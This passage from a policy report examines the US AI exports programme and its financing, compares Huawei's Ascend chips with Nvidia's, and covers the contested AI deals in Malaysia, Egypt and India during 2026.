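From a buyer's point of view, the weakest part of the proposal is its preference for cloud services. Lu and Winter-Levy favor them partly because Washington can restrict access "as needed". IFP also recommends American-run cloud services, which let the operator check its customers and revoke their access. It expects these services to create "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". The same control and dependence that appeal to Washington give foreign governments good reason to avoid the cloud. Persuading them to use it became harder after the withdrawal of Anthropic's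 models in June 2026.

### Criticism of the call for proposals

By mid-2026 Washington had a programme, but some of the same criticism still applied. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, an essay by Winter-Levy and Tawil, points out that the call names no target countries and explains its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. It suggests that Commerce may have given so little detail because it had no view, did not want to defend its view in public, or intended to follow whatever companies proposed.

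The essay's main test is additionality, or whether government support changes what happens. If a company would have made the sale anyway, the support is wasted. The first project marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry and existing American suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil want companies to name the specific obstacle blocking a deal and explain how the government could remove it. A Brazilian bank might want political risk insurance, for example, while a ministry elsewhere might need an agreement on where its data can be stored.

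They also think a federal label can put buyers off. France hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud without such a label, and still faced years of controversy over possible American access before it switched to a French supplier. A package promoted by the US government would be an easier target for this kind of criticism. In the rare cases where Washington starts a deal itself, they suggest that officials turn the foreign buyer's needs into a clear specification, collect offers from American companies and let the buyer choose. Competition would make the buyer less worried about being tied to one company.

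The call favours markets with proven demand and real competition from the technology of countries such as China, which is close to what Just Security's essay recommends. The essay therefore slightly overstates its case when it says the call gives no criteria for choosing markets. But the preference has no consequences, because Commerce can approve as many packages as it likes, so a strong proposal for Indonesia doesn't displace a weak one for South Korea.

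IFP's advice, written for a Commerce consultation in December 2025 and later updated, focuses on what the packages contain. IFP warned that offers the size of a data centre would exclude many developing countries, which may lack reliable electricity or a clear idea of what they want AI to do. It also wanted large American companies to be able to apply alone, and suggested giving priority to markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It opposed spending the programme's money in the European Union, where American companies are already strong, or in the Gulf, where the US government is already active.

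The call partly addresses these objections. It sets no minimum size, lets one company cover several layers and provides for a broad interpretation of the layers. The on-demand route does more to address them. The rules now allow a small, useful package, but a ministry with few technical staff still needs help working out what to ask for.

Officials promoting the programme talk much more about what the United States gains than about what the buyer gains. According to the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, told companies the programme would "support high-value U.S. jobs" and build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology. IFP advises officials to stop talking about American "dominance" abroad and focus on the customer's problems. It also proposes a hardware and software kit that governments could use to test American models and compare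 them with their competitors. A health ministry would find this more useful than an official endorsement, because it could check the models' answers about vaccinations in its own languages before signing a contract.

Lu and Winter-Levy add that US policies outside technology affect the appeal of American AI exports. They mention tariffs, entry restrictions on citizens of more than 50 countries, and the end of foreign assistance. A government facing all three may doubt that the United States will be a reliable supplier for the life of a data centre.

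### How much money is available, and on what terms

Two federal lenders are likely to provide most of the financing. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) helps foreign customers buy American goods, including by guaranteeing their loans so that private banks charge less interest. The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) backs investment projects abroad and insures them against risks such as expropriation and war. A smaller agency, the Trade and Development Agency, pays for feasibility studies.

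IFP puts the combined authority of the DFC and EXIM at about $305 billion over six years, including $205 billion for the DFC after Congress expanded it. That averages about $51 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $650 billion that American hyperscalers were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The money also has to cover ports, power stations and everything else the two lenders support. EXIM's leaders have signalled that all of its remaining $100 billion could go to energy and critical minerals, leaving nothing for AI.

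Public money can still have a large effect in a small market. A guarantee may persuade a bank to make a loan many times larger than the guarantee's expected cost to the public. IFP cites audited figures showing $231 of American exports for every dollar the Trade and Development Agency spent in the 2024 financial year, but this ratio doesn't measure how many of those exports would have happened without the agency.

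China's advantage comes from both prices and loans. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Huawei and other companies receive tens of billions of dollars in grants, credit and tax breaks, and that by some estimates Chinese digital products sell for up to 30 to 40 percent less than competing products. State banks lend without demanding economic or political reforms, though they may have unwritten expectations about the borrower's foreign policy. They also accept borrowers that Western banks would refuse, but unpaid debts may now be making them more careful.

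Cheaper American loans may not be enough. Suppose a government borrows the full price of a small data centre, which costs $100 million from an American supplier or $70 million from a Chinese one. The interest rates below are illustrative.

| Offer | Amount borrowed | Terms | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, commercial loan | $100 million | 8% over 10 years | $14.9 million |
| American, subsidised loan | $100 million | 4% over 10 years | $12.3 million |
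| Chinese, commercial loan | $70 million | 8% over 10 years | $10.4 million |

Halving the interest rate closes a little more than half of the gap. To match the Chinese payment over ten years, an American lender would have to charge about 0.8 percent. It could instead charge 4 percent and allow slightly more than 12 years for repayment, but the government would then be paying for longer, perhaps after the chips had become obsolete. If a Chinese state bank also subsidised its loan, the gap would widen again. The comparison applies only to projects small enough for China to supply.

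American lenders' rules add to the problem. EXIM has a programme meant to help exporters compete with China in ten industries, including AI. Between 2020 and 2023, 88 percent of the programme's support went to renewable energy and wireless communications, leaving 12 percent for AI and the other seven industries. A limit on EXIM's overall default rate discourages it from lending to risky borrowers. EXIM also normally requires 51 percent of a project's value to come from American goods or services. This requirement is separate from the Exports Program's hardware test, so a group could pass one and fail the other.

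Lu and Winter-Levy want Congress to loosen these rules and the income thresholds that restrict where the DFC can work. They also want one person in the White House to be in charge of AI export promotion. The DFC's larger limit meets one of their requests, but it doesn't ensure that any of the money goes to AI. They also suggest working with the World Bank, which authorised $117.5 billion in support in 2024, compared with EXIM's $8.4 billion. The World Bank could pay for a data centre's electricity and connections, but its job is development, and it doesn't have to prefer an American supplier.

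### The case for letting companies choose

The administration responds that industry should lead. Companies know their products and customers better than officials do, and they lose money if a data centre stands empty. Even the Just Security essay acknowledges that deals started by the government can be slow, poorly suited to the customer or based on a misreading of demand, and that the sales most in need of public help are the most likely to fail commercially. A government that chose countries first and looked for customers afterwards could pay for the wrong projects.

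Officials' time is limited too. According to IFP, the US government spent a year on intensive, high-level talks with the UAE before announcing its AI agreements there. It cannot do the same in dozens of countries. An open programme lets companies find promising buyers on their own and ask an embassy for help when they need it.

Publishing a list of priority countries could also cause offence. The AI Diffusion Rule upset governments placed in its middle group, and a country left off a new list might likewise conclude that Washington gives it low priority. Countries on the list might ask for better terms, knowing how much Washington wanted the sale. The call avoids both problems by stating only a general preference for contested markets.

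The U.S. Department of Commerce can also point to its results. Its *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports $383 billion in contracts that companies won with official support between January 2025 and October 2026, more than five times the figure for the same period under Biden. But the total covers every industry and does not identify which contracts depended on that support. IFP proposes better measures for AI: how long a data centre takes to open, how much of it customers use, whether they renew their contracts and how much private investment the public money attracts.

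The two sides disagree more about priorities than about products. Companies are better placed than the government to decide whether a hospital needs a chatbot or a scheduling system. But they have little reason to enter a poor market early just to help Washington keep Huawei out. Government officials still have to decide whether the next loan guarantee or ambassador's visit goes to Jakarta or Seoul. If Commerce waits for proposals, the companies with the best-staffed export departments will make much of that decision.

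### Signs of a country strategy by December 2026

The November announcement offers little evidence of a strategy. IANS and Stan both describe a menu of suppliers that officials will offer to foreign customers, and neither mentions a priority country. The Commerce Department knows which markets the companies prefer, because every application had to name at least one. Without revealing commercial secrets, it could publish how many of the 33 groups named each country. This would show whether any intend to sell in Nigeria or whether most plan to sell in Europe and the Gulf.

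The larger deals have followed the pattern that Lu and Winter-Levy criticised. A week after naming the 33 groups, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it had agreed to allow the export of "tens of billions of dollars" of chips to Qatar. The State Department also launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports. When Commerce announced the call for proposals in March, Kimmitt said American leadership depended on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

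Brazil and Indonesia are the only countries that both IFP and Lu and Winter-Levy suggest as priorities. Both fall under the new licence requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). One part of the Commerce Department was therefore preparing to market AI packages in these countries while another made it harder to ship the chips. BIS may be right about the risk of diversion, but if the department had a plan for Brazil, it could have announced the two measures together and explained how a trustworthy Brazilian buyer would get its licence quickly.

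The exemption for American-owned recipients suggests a different kind of strategy, based on who runs the equipment. It fits the advice to favour American-run cloud services, but it also gives local companies a reason to talk to Huawei.

The menu was only three weeks old in early December, so a lack of sales to developing countries would prove little. The on-demand route should provide better evidence, since each application will involve a specific deal and a known buyer. It will also show whether federal lenders are willing to finance a modest project in a poor country, where the company may be unable to make the sale without them.

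## Huawei's Ascend chips in Malaysia and Egypt

In 2026 the governments of Egypt and Malaysia considered running their AI on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 of the chips in August, and by September Malaysia was leaning towards Ascend for a national AI system. American officials responded with offers to both countries. Huawei can supply projects of this size, but its chips are too slow and too few to replace Nvidia's in very large data centres. Foreign buyers also take a legal risk, because the US government thinks Huawei probably made the chips in breach of American export rules.

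### How Ascend compares with Nvidia

The 910C, the chip Malaysia considered, consists of two older 910B processors in one package. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in autumn 2025 that on paper it performs slightly worse than Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. He said there is reason to think it does quite a bit worse in practice.

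The 950 series comes next. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks in China* (2025), Huawei planned to release the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. A year later, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the 960 will come in two versions and that the training version will arrive three quarters early, which would mean early 2027.

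| Chip | Computing speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | Slightly below 1 on paper | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | About 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | About 0.5 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 3.5 | 8 |

The speeds for the 950 series and the B300 follow from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis by Somala and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. They put the 950 at half the speed of an H100 and a seventh the speed of a B300.

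In Huawei's own plans, the newer Ascend chip looks slower than the older one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed this out and suggested that Huawei's factories might be struggling. Another part of the explanation is that Huawei is designing its newer chips around shorter, less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. A buyer whose model needs longer numbers might gain nothing from the upgrade, so it should test its model on both chips before choosing.

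Memory speed matters most when a model is generating an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). If it has to read 40 gigabytes each time, a B300 could produce at most 200 tokens per second for one user, a 950DT 100 and a 950PR 40. The 950DT would be fast enough for a chatbot, since few people read 100 tokens per second.

### More chips and more electricity

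Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links up to 384 910C chips (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes it as a rival to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system was about 1.7 times as fast as the Nvidia rack but drew about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of work.

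A small government project can tolerate this inefficiency. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity for one Huawei system would cost about $280,000 a year, far less than the equipment. The inefficiency would matter more to a company planning a gigawatt campus, because it would more than halve the computing the company could get from its power supply.

Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips. Inside an Nvidia rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Somala and Bye explain that Huawei cannot provide this for thousands of chips, so neighbouring chips get fast connections and distant ones get slower connections. Matching the raw speed of 72 B300s would take about 500 Ascend 950s, and some jobs would lose time while distant chips exchanged results.

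McGuire said that when American officials compared the two countries' capacity, they assumed China could combine chips without any such loss. Huawei still came out far behind because it could not build enough systems.

### Training a model and running one

Training a model demands more of chips than running a finished one (inference). During training, thousands of processors have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one faulty connection can delay the rest. Inference is easier to divide up because separate groups of chips can answer users in Cairo and Alexandria without waiting for each other. The health ministry only needs inference for its chatbot, though it might also fine-tune a model on local medical terms.

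Many leading Chinese models already run on Ascend, including Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's R1, which Huawei's engineers ran on a 384-chip system in 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp supported Ascend from its release in September 2025. All of these models are open-weight, so a ministry could run them on its own Huawei hardware.

Fewer models have been trained on Chinese chips, but the number is growing, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Huawei trained its own Pangu models on Ascend. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more ambitious case, in which the delivery company Meituan reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip was half as fast as an H100, the cluster had about 12 times the raw computing power that DeepSeek used for V3, so the difficult part would have been keeping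 all the chips working together, not their speed.

Software handicaps Ascend more than the hardware figures suggest. Most AI developers have learned to program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and code written directly for CUDA does not run on Ascend, which uses Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, which implies that some still cause problems.

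This matters less to a ministry that picks a popular Chinese model, because someone has probably already adapted the model to Ascend. A local start-up with its own CUDA code would have to rewrite and test parts of it, and might need help from a Huawei engineer. That work would also make switching back expensive.

### How many chips are left for export

Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Since each chip is also much slower, Huawei will produce only about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire cited two lower figures, a Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and a Bloomberg report of 600,000 for 2026. Some of the disagreement may come from whether chips or processors are counted, because 600,000 910C chips contain 1.2 million processors.

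Shortages of chipmaking equipment and memory hold Huawei back. American export controls prevent SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits, so SMIC fits fewer transistors into the same space than TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei can make its chips larger to compensate, but larger chips cost more and are more often defective. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a stack of fast memory placed beside the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* describes Huawei's own version, but supply is still short.

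Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit for now. As Chinese factories make more of it, the weakness of the chips themselves should become the main problem. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, but Nvidia expects to do this in 2028 with more advanced circuits. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030.

Chinese customers want nearly everything that Huawei can make. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers in China, and Peddie notes that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. Huawei made that admission before Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving money from Nvidia to domestic suppliers in response to the November export rule. McGuire argues that China would have to meet demand at home before it could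 compete seriously abroad.

But a government can put a foreign sale ahead of a domestic one if the sale is small. Huawei makes 1.5 million chips a year, or about 4,100 a day, so Egypt's 2,008 would take about half a day to make and would hardly affect domestic buyers such as Tencent. Replacing the chips that Washington has promised Qatar, if they were B300s, would take more than a million Ascend 950s a year, or about 70 percent of Huawei's chip output.

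The claim that China will fill any gap America leaves is therefore wrong for a Gulf campus but plausible for a ministry's data centre. Even small sales were difficult until recently. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a few thousand of its second-best processors, because it could not make enough 910Cs. It does not appear to have completed any of those deals. A year later it offered Egypt its newest chips, which suggests that supply has improved, though the 950 series was still in limited production in September 2026.

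### The American warning of May 2025

A government that buys Ascend chips may break American law even if no American company is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why in guidance published on 13 May 2025, the same day it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips that Huawei had probably made in violation of American export regulations.

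US export regulations cover some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Chinese factories use American equipment, and BIS presumes that advanced Chinese chips fall under this rule. Huawei is on the Entity List, so it would need a licence, which BIS thinks it probably lacked. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know to be the product of a violation. Publishing the guidance also made it much harder for buyers to claim they did not know.

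BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, then changed the announcement to a warning about the risks. This softened the tone, but the legal argument stayed the same. Possible penalties include fines, prison and the loss of access to American exports. The only safe use BIS described was testing a chip to find out how it works.

The guidance does not name the 950 series, but the chips it lists are only examples. If a 950 is half as fast as an H100, its total processing performance would be about 7,900, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest American chip controls begin. An Egyptian official would be unwise to assume that the guidance does not cover the newer chip.

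*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) points out that Washington is claiming authority over a transaction between two other countries, and that no government has yet tested this claim by publicly refusing to comply. The company that operates the data centre has more to fear than Malaysian ministers, whom American prosecutors are unlikely to arrest. If the company is a telecoms operator that also buys Nvidia servers, uses American software and borrows in dollars, losing access to American exports could cost it far more than the Ascend contract was worth.

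Obeying Washington is also risky. A week after BIS published the guidance, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian company with a large business in China could therefore face threats from both governments over the same purchase.

### Malaysia's single system becomes two

Malaysia first ran into this problem within days of the guidance. On 19 May 2025, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation. The trade ministry described the plan as a private company's project, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

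The government then set aside 2 billion ringgit, just under $500 million, for its own "sovereign AI" system, meant to give Malaysia more control over its national data. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 7 September 2026 that officials were leaning towards Huawei's hardware and considering the 910C, one of the chips BIS had named. They had signed nothing, and it was unclear how many chips they would buy.

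Choosing Huawei's chips would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to have openly picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. One person familiar with the discussions said the government saw the decision as purely commercial (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had said that Malaysia did not want to be only a consumer of foreign technology. The government was also encouraging local telecoms companies to offer complete AI systems with foreign partners, so Huawei might have provided the machines while a Malaysian company dealt with the ministries.

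In late October Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar and asked him to give American companies a role. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which retells a later Bloomberg report, Rubio argued that Malaysia had brought Huawei into its 5G networks alongside Sweden's Ericsson, so it should make similar room for Americans in AI. He proposed a group led by IBM, with Nvidia and Amazon Web Services as members, a smaller version of the consortia that the Commerce Department was preparing to market abroad.

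Donald Trump and Anwar announced their cooperation on 18 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen for an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The United States said it intended to provide $50 million in financing, plus technical assistance and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). *'Whoever wins SI wins'* (Stan, 2026) describes the offer as part of a wider American package for Southeast Asia that included AI clouds for the Philippines and a $1 billion data centre in Brunei.

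The $50 million is about a tenth of what Malaysia had already budgeted. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 million per megawatt, it would pay for less than 2 megawatts, or perhaps 800 Nvidia chips. That would be a useful system for a government, with more computing power than Huawei offered Egypt. But "financing" may mean a loan that Malaysia would have to repay.

The US offer also came with a promise of American chips, which Huawei could not match. On 19 November, a day after the announcement, BIS began requiring a licence for most advanced chips going to Malaysia. According to ifeng, American export limits will not affect the system that Washington is supporting. Other Malaysian buyers were waiting for permission.

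On 9 December Free Malaysia Today (2026) carried Bloomberg's report that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. Malaysian officials were reportedly unhappy with Washington's request but intended to accept it. The plan fits the policy of neutrality between the United States and China that The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes. The legal question remains open because the Chinese system may still use chips that BIS has warned against, and Washington has not said publicly that it will overlook their use.

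### Which data goes where

Malaysia had designed the project as one platform for all government data, including classified files. Its officials now have to decide how two systems will work together and what data each will hold, and each way of dividing the data creates a different problem.

| Way of dividing the data | What it would achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| By secrecy | Keeps the most sensitive files away from one of the two suppliers | Shows the other supplier's government which system to target |
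| By ministry | Gives each ministry one system to learn | Services that combine records have to move them between systems |
| Public services on one system, internal work on the other | Separates citizens' chatbots from confidential documents | The public system still handles health and tax records |
| Copies on both | Lets one system take over if the other stops | Exposes everything to both suppliers |

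Putting classified files on the American system would probably please Washington, which might otherwise hesitate to share intelligence. But each supplier has to obey its own government. Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in an Ascend chip, though Malaysia would have as much trouble ruling one out as China had with Nvidia's H20.

The supplier's access matters more than the chip's brand. It would be sensible to settle whether Malaysian staff or the foreign company will operate each system before deciding which files to put on it.

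Having two suppliers could protect Malaysia from being cut off, but only if each system has a tested model ready and a current copy of the other's records. Anyone worried about Chinese access would want to keep such a copy off the Huawei system. Malaysia could reduce this conflict by encrypting the backup, giving the keys only to its own officials, and decrypting it in an emergency.

Two systems also need two sets of spare parts and engineers who know two kinds of software. If the 2 billion ringgit has to pay for both, each will be smaller than the original. Having separate companies operate them would also reduce a legal risk. If one company operated both, an American penalty for using Ascend chips could stop it from getting parts for the Nvidia system, and Malaysia would lose its backup when it needed it.

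### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt had asked for bids to build government data centres. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes Huawei's offer, which Bloomberg uncovered on 26 August. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600 chips, either the same kind or older 910Bs, for running trained models in two smaller clusters. It planned to build everything in 12 months.

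The 2,008 chips together would have roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia chips. The training cluster would be about a third as powerful as the one DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek needed about two months, so Egypt would need about six to train a similar model, even if Huawei's software caused no delays. Improving the Arabic of an existing open-weight model would be more realistic.

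Huawei proposed using the chips in data centres that would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese company on the American Entity List since 2019. In a 102-page presentation, the two companies described systems to recognise vehicles and people using a national population database, and a platform that would show the whole city on one screen. One slide displayed the badge of China's public security ministry among its examples.

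A buyer who accepts this offer could not later replace the chips without also replacing or adapting the cameras' software, the database connections and the police's working methods. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) similarly argues that maintenance, security and future upgrades might keep Egypt tied to its first supplier for years. Egyptians also face a danger that does not depend on any foreign power, because their own government could use the system to watch them.

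When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. Al-Eqtisadiah notes that this may have been the first time the United States and China competed directly for the same government AI tender. It was unclear whether American officials had warned Cairo about the legal risk of Ascend, or whether they would limit how Egypt used American chips. They could set such limits because AI chips have needed an American licence to enter Egypt since 2023. Offering the same surveillance system with better chips would help Washington compete with China but would not improve Egyptians' privacy.

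Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi to "expand cooperation" on AI. A week later, Vodafone Business, the African technology company Cassava and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric signed a $1 billion deal for a data centre with Nvidia technology. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) gives the centre's initial capacity as 20 megawatts. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) gives its planned size as 200 megawatts and treats the announcement as an American success.

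That is partly right. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the first 20 megawatts could run about 10,000 Nvidia chips, with many times the computing power of Huawei's proposal. But $1 billion is far too little for a full 200-megawatt AI data centre, which would cost about $6 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt. The $1 billion might cover the buildings, power and cooling, while customers or later investors pay for most of the chips. So far, the 20-megawatt figure is more reliable than the 200-megawatt one.

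The project is also not a clear victory over Huawei. Vodafone is British, and the project is commercial. Cassava will operate the data centre and rent out computing time, while Huawei had offered a system for the state's own use, so Egypt could accept both. A government that wants to keep its police and military files to itself might still prefer machines in its own building to renting Cassava's.

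More American business followed. *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Egypt's communications ministry began preparing an agreement with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups. *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (XOL Africa, 2026) reports that in November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million data centre in Egypt's new capital. Neither project shows that Egypt has rejected Huawei.

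### What drew Washington's attention

There is little evidence that price was decisive in either country. Adeli thinks Huawei's Egyptian bid was probably cheaper than an American one would have been, but neither its price nor that of the 910Cs Malaysia considered is public. Huawei's promise to finish in a year may have mattered as much as price to Egypt, where the government wants to expand its data centres quickly and American companies had shown little interest.

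Finance was a modest part of the American offer to Malaysia. Malaysia had budgeted nearly $500 million for its project and would not have redesigned it for $50 million alone. Getting Nvidia chips without a long wait and avoiding the risk of annoying Washington were probably stronger reasons. In Egypt, most of the known money came from companies.

Malaysia wanted to keep national data out of foreign hands, while Egypt's tender was for systems that would also give the state more control over its own people. Huawei's offer suited both governments because it put the equipment inside the country and, as far as is known, came without American conditions on its use. Malaysia has since had to give up some control to get the American system, because Washington chose which companies to propose.

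Bargaining power best explains the timing. A few thousand slow chips were enough to bring both countries new offers. American companies had not treated Egypt as an important AI market, and the administration had not made it a priority in its AI diplomacy, until officials learned of Huawei's bid. The secretary of state called Malaysia about seven weeks after Bloomberg reported that the country was leaning towards Ascend.

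Threatening to buy from Huawei works only while Huawei's offer is believable, which it is for an order of 2,000 chips but not for one of 100,000. The tactic also gives other governments a reason to invite a Huawei bid, whether or not they want the equipment. To avoid that, American officials would have to make offers before Huawei does.

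## India: a large buyer that wants its own AI

India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, so it could not easily use a Huawei bid to get a better American offer, the way Malaysia and Egypt did. But it offers American companies a very large market, and they have promised to invest tens of billions of dollars there. Washington has also brought India into Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. In December 2026 Indian companies could import American AI chips without the licence that Malaysian companies now need. However, the Indian and American governments still had not signed the trade agreement they announced in February, and India had no guarantee that its access to chips would last.

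### The government's pool of chips

The Indian government approved its AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion. About $500 million of this was set aside for computing power, according to the Carnegie India article *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026). The first target was 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and the programme's pool had about 38,000 by late 2025.

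Private companies supply these chips from data centres in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and other cities, and the government subsidises their use. It covers 40 percent of the cost of ordinary work, such as running an application, and all of the computing cost for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt (Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). Users pay about ₹65 (70 cents) per GPU per hour, roughly a third of the global average.

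The current size of the pool is uncertain. On 17 February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would add 20,000 GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). Five weeks later a junior minister gave parliament a total of 38,231, hardly more than before. *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* puts the pool at 62,000, with a target of 200,000, but the government's Digital India site still listed "more than 38 thousand" in November.

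By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million hours of GPU time, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running day and night would supply that in about ten days. The approved time would be enough for three training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's. The total may leave out the chips reserved for foundation models. If it includes them, most of the pool is either idle or used by customers who pay the full price.

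The suppliers may soon have more foreign customers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that successful bidders will probably sell computing capacity abroad. The November rule on remote access also applies in India, so the suppliers would have to watch for large Chinese customers.

### Private investment

Private companies plan to spend far more than the government. In late 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud services and AI, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 for all its Indian businesses, including online retail. The total of $67.5 billion is about 60 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, though the companies will spend it over several years and not all of it on AI.

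Indian companies are also buying American chips. Yotta, a data-centre company, plans a $7.5 billion project in Delhi with 95,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, the project would need about 190 megawatts, nearly as much as the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. The commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, has spoken of $200 billion in potential data-centre investment, but this is an ambition rather than a total of signed contracts.

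These projects all put chips in India, but they differ in who controls them. Google could still cut off an Indian customer in Visakhapatnam, whereas Yotta would own its machines.

### Indian models and Chinese models

The government had selected 20 foundation-model proposals by August 2026. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight are for small language models. Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket launched models at the Delhi summit in February. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that some of them beat leading international models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents.

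Indian models that do well on regional benchmarks are still weaker than Claude or GPT at programming and science, and experts interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) think closing the gap will take much more than cheap GPUs. But a state health department may mainly want a chatbot that can read a scanned form and answer in Marathi. A model that is weaker overall could be better for that, and an Indian developer is less exposed to orders from the US government.

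India treats Chinese models more leniently than other Chinese technology. In June 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the border, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and later hundreds more. Since 2021 telecoms operators have had to buy new equipment from sources the government trusts, which in practice excludes Huawei and ZTE. Yet in January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers. The same week, the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices.

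Both decisions make sense if the main aim is to keep officials' data from foreign developers, though India would still have to test the downloaded models. American companies could still lose sales. If an Indian start-up builds its product on DeepSeek's free weights, nobody in China can see its data, but it has less reason to pay for an American model.

### What Washington has offered

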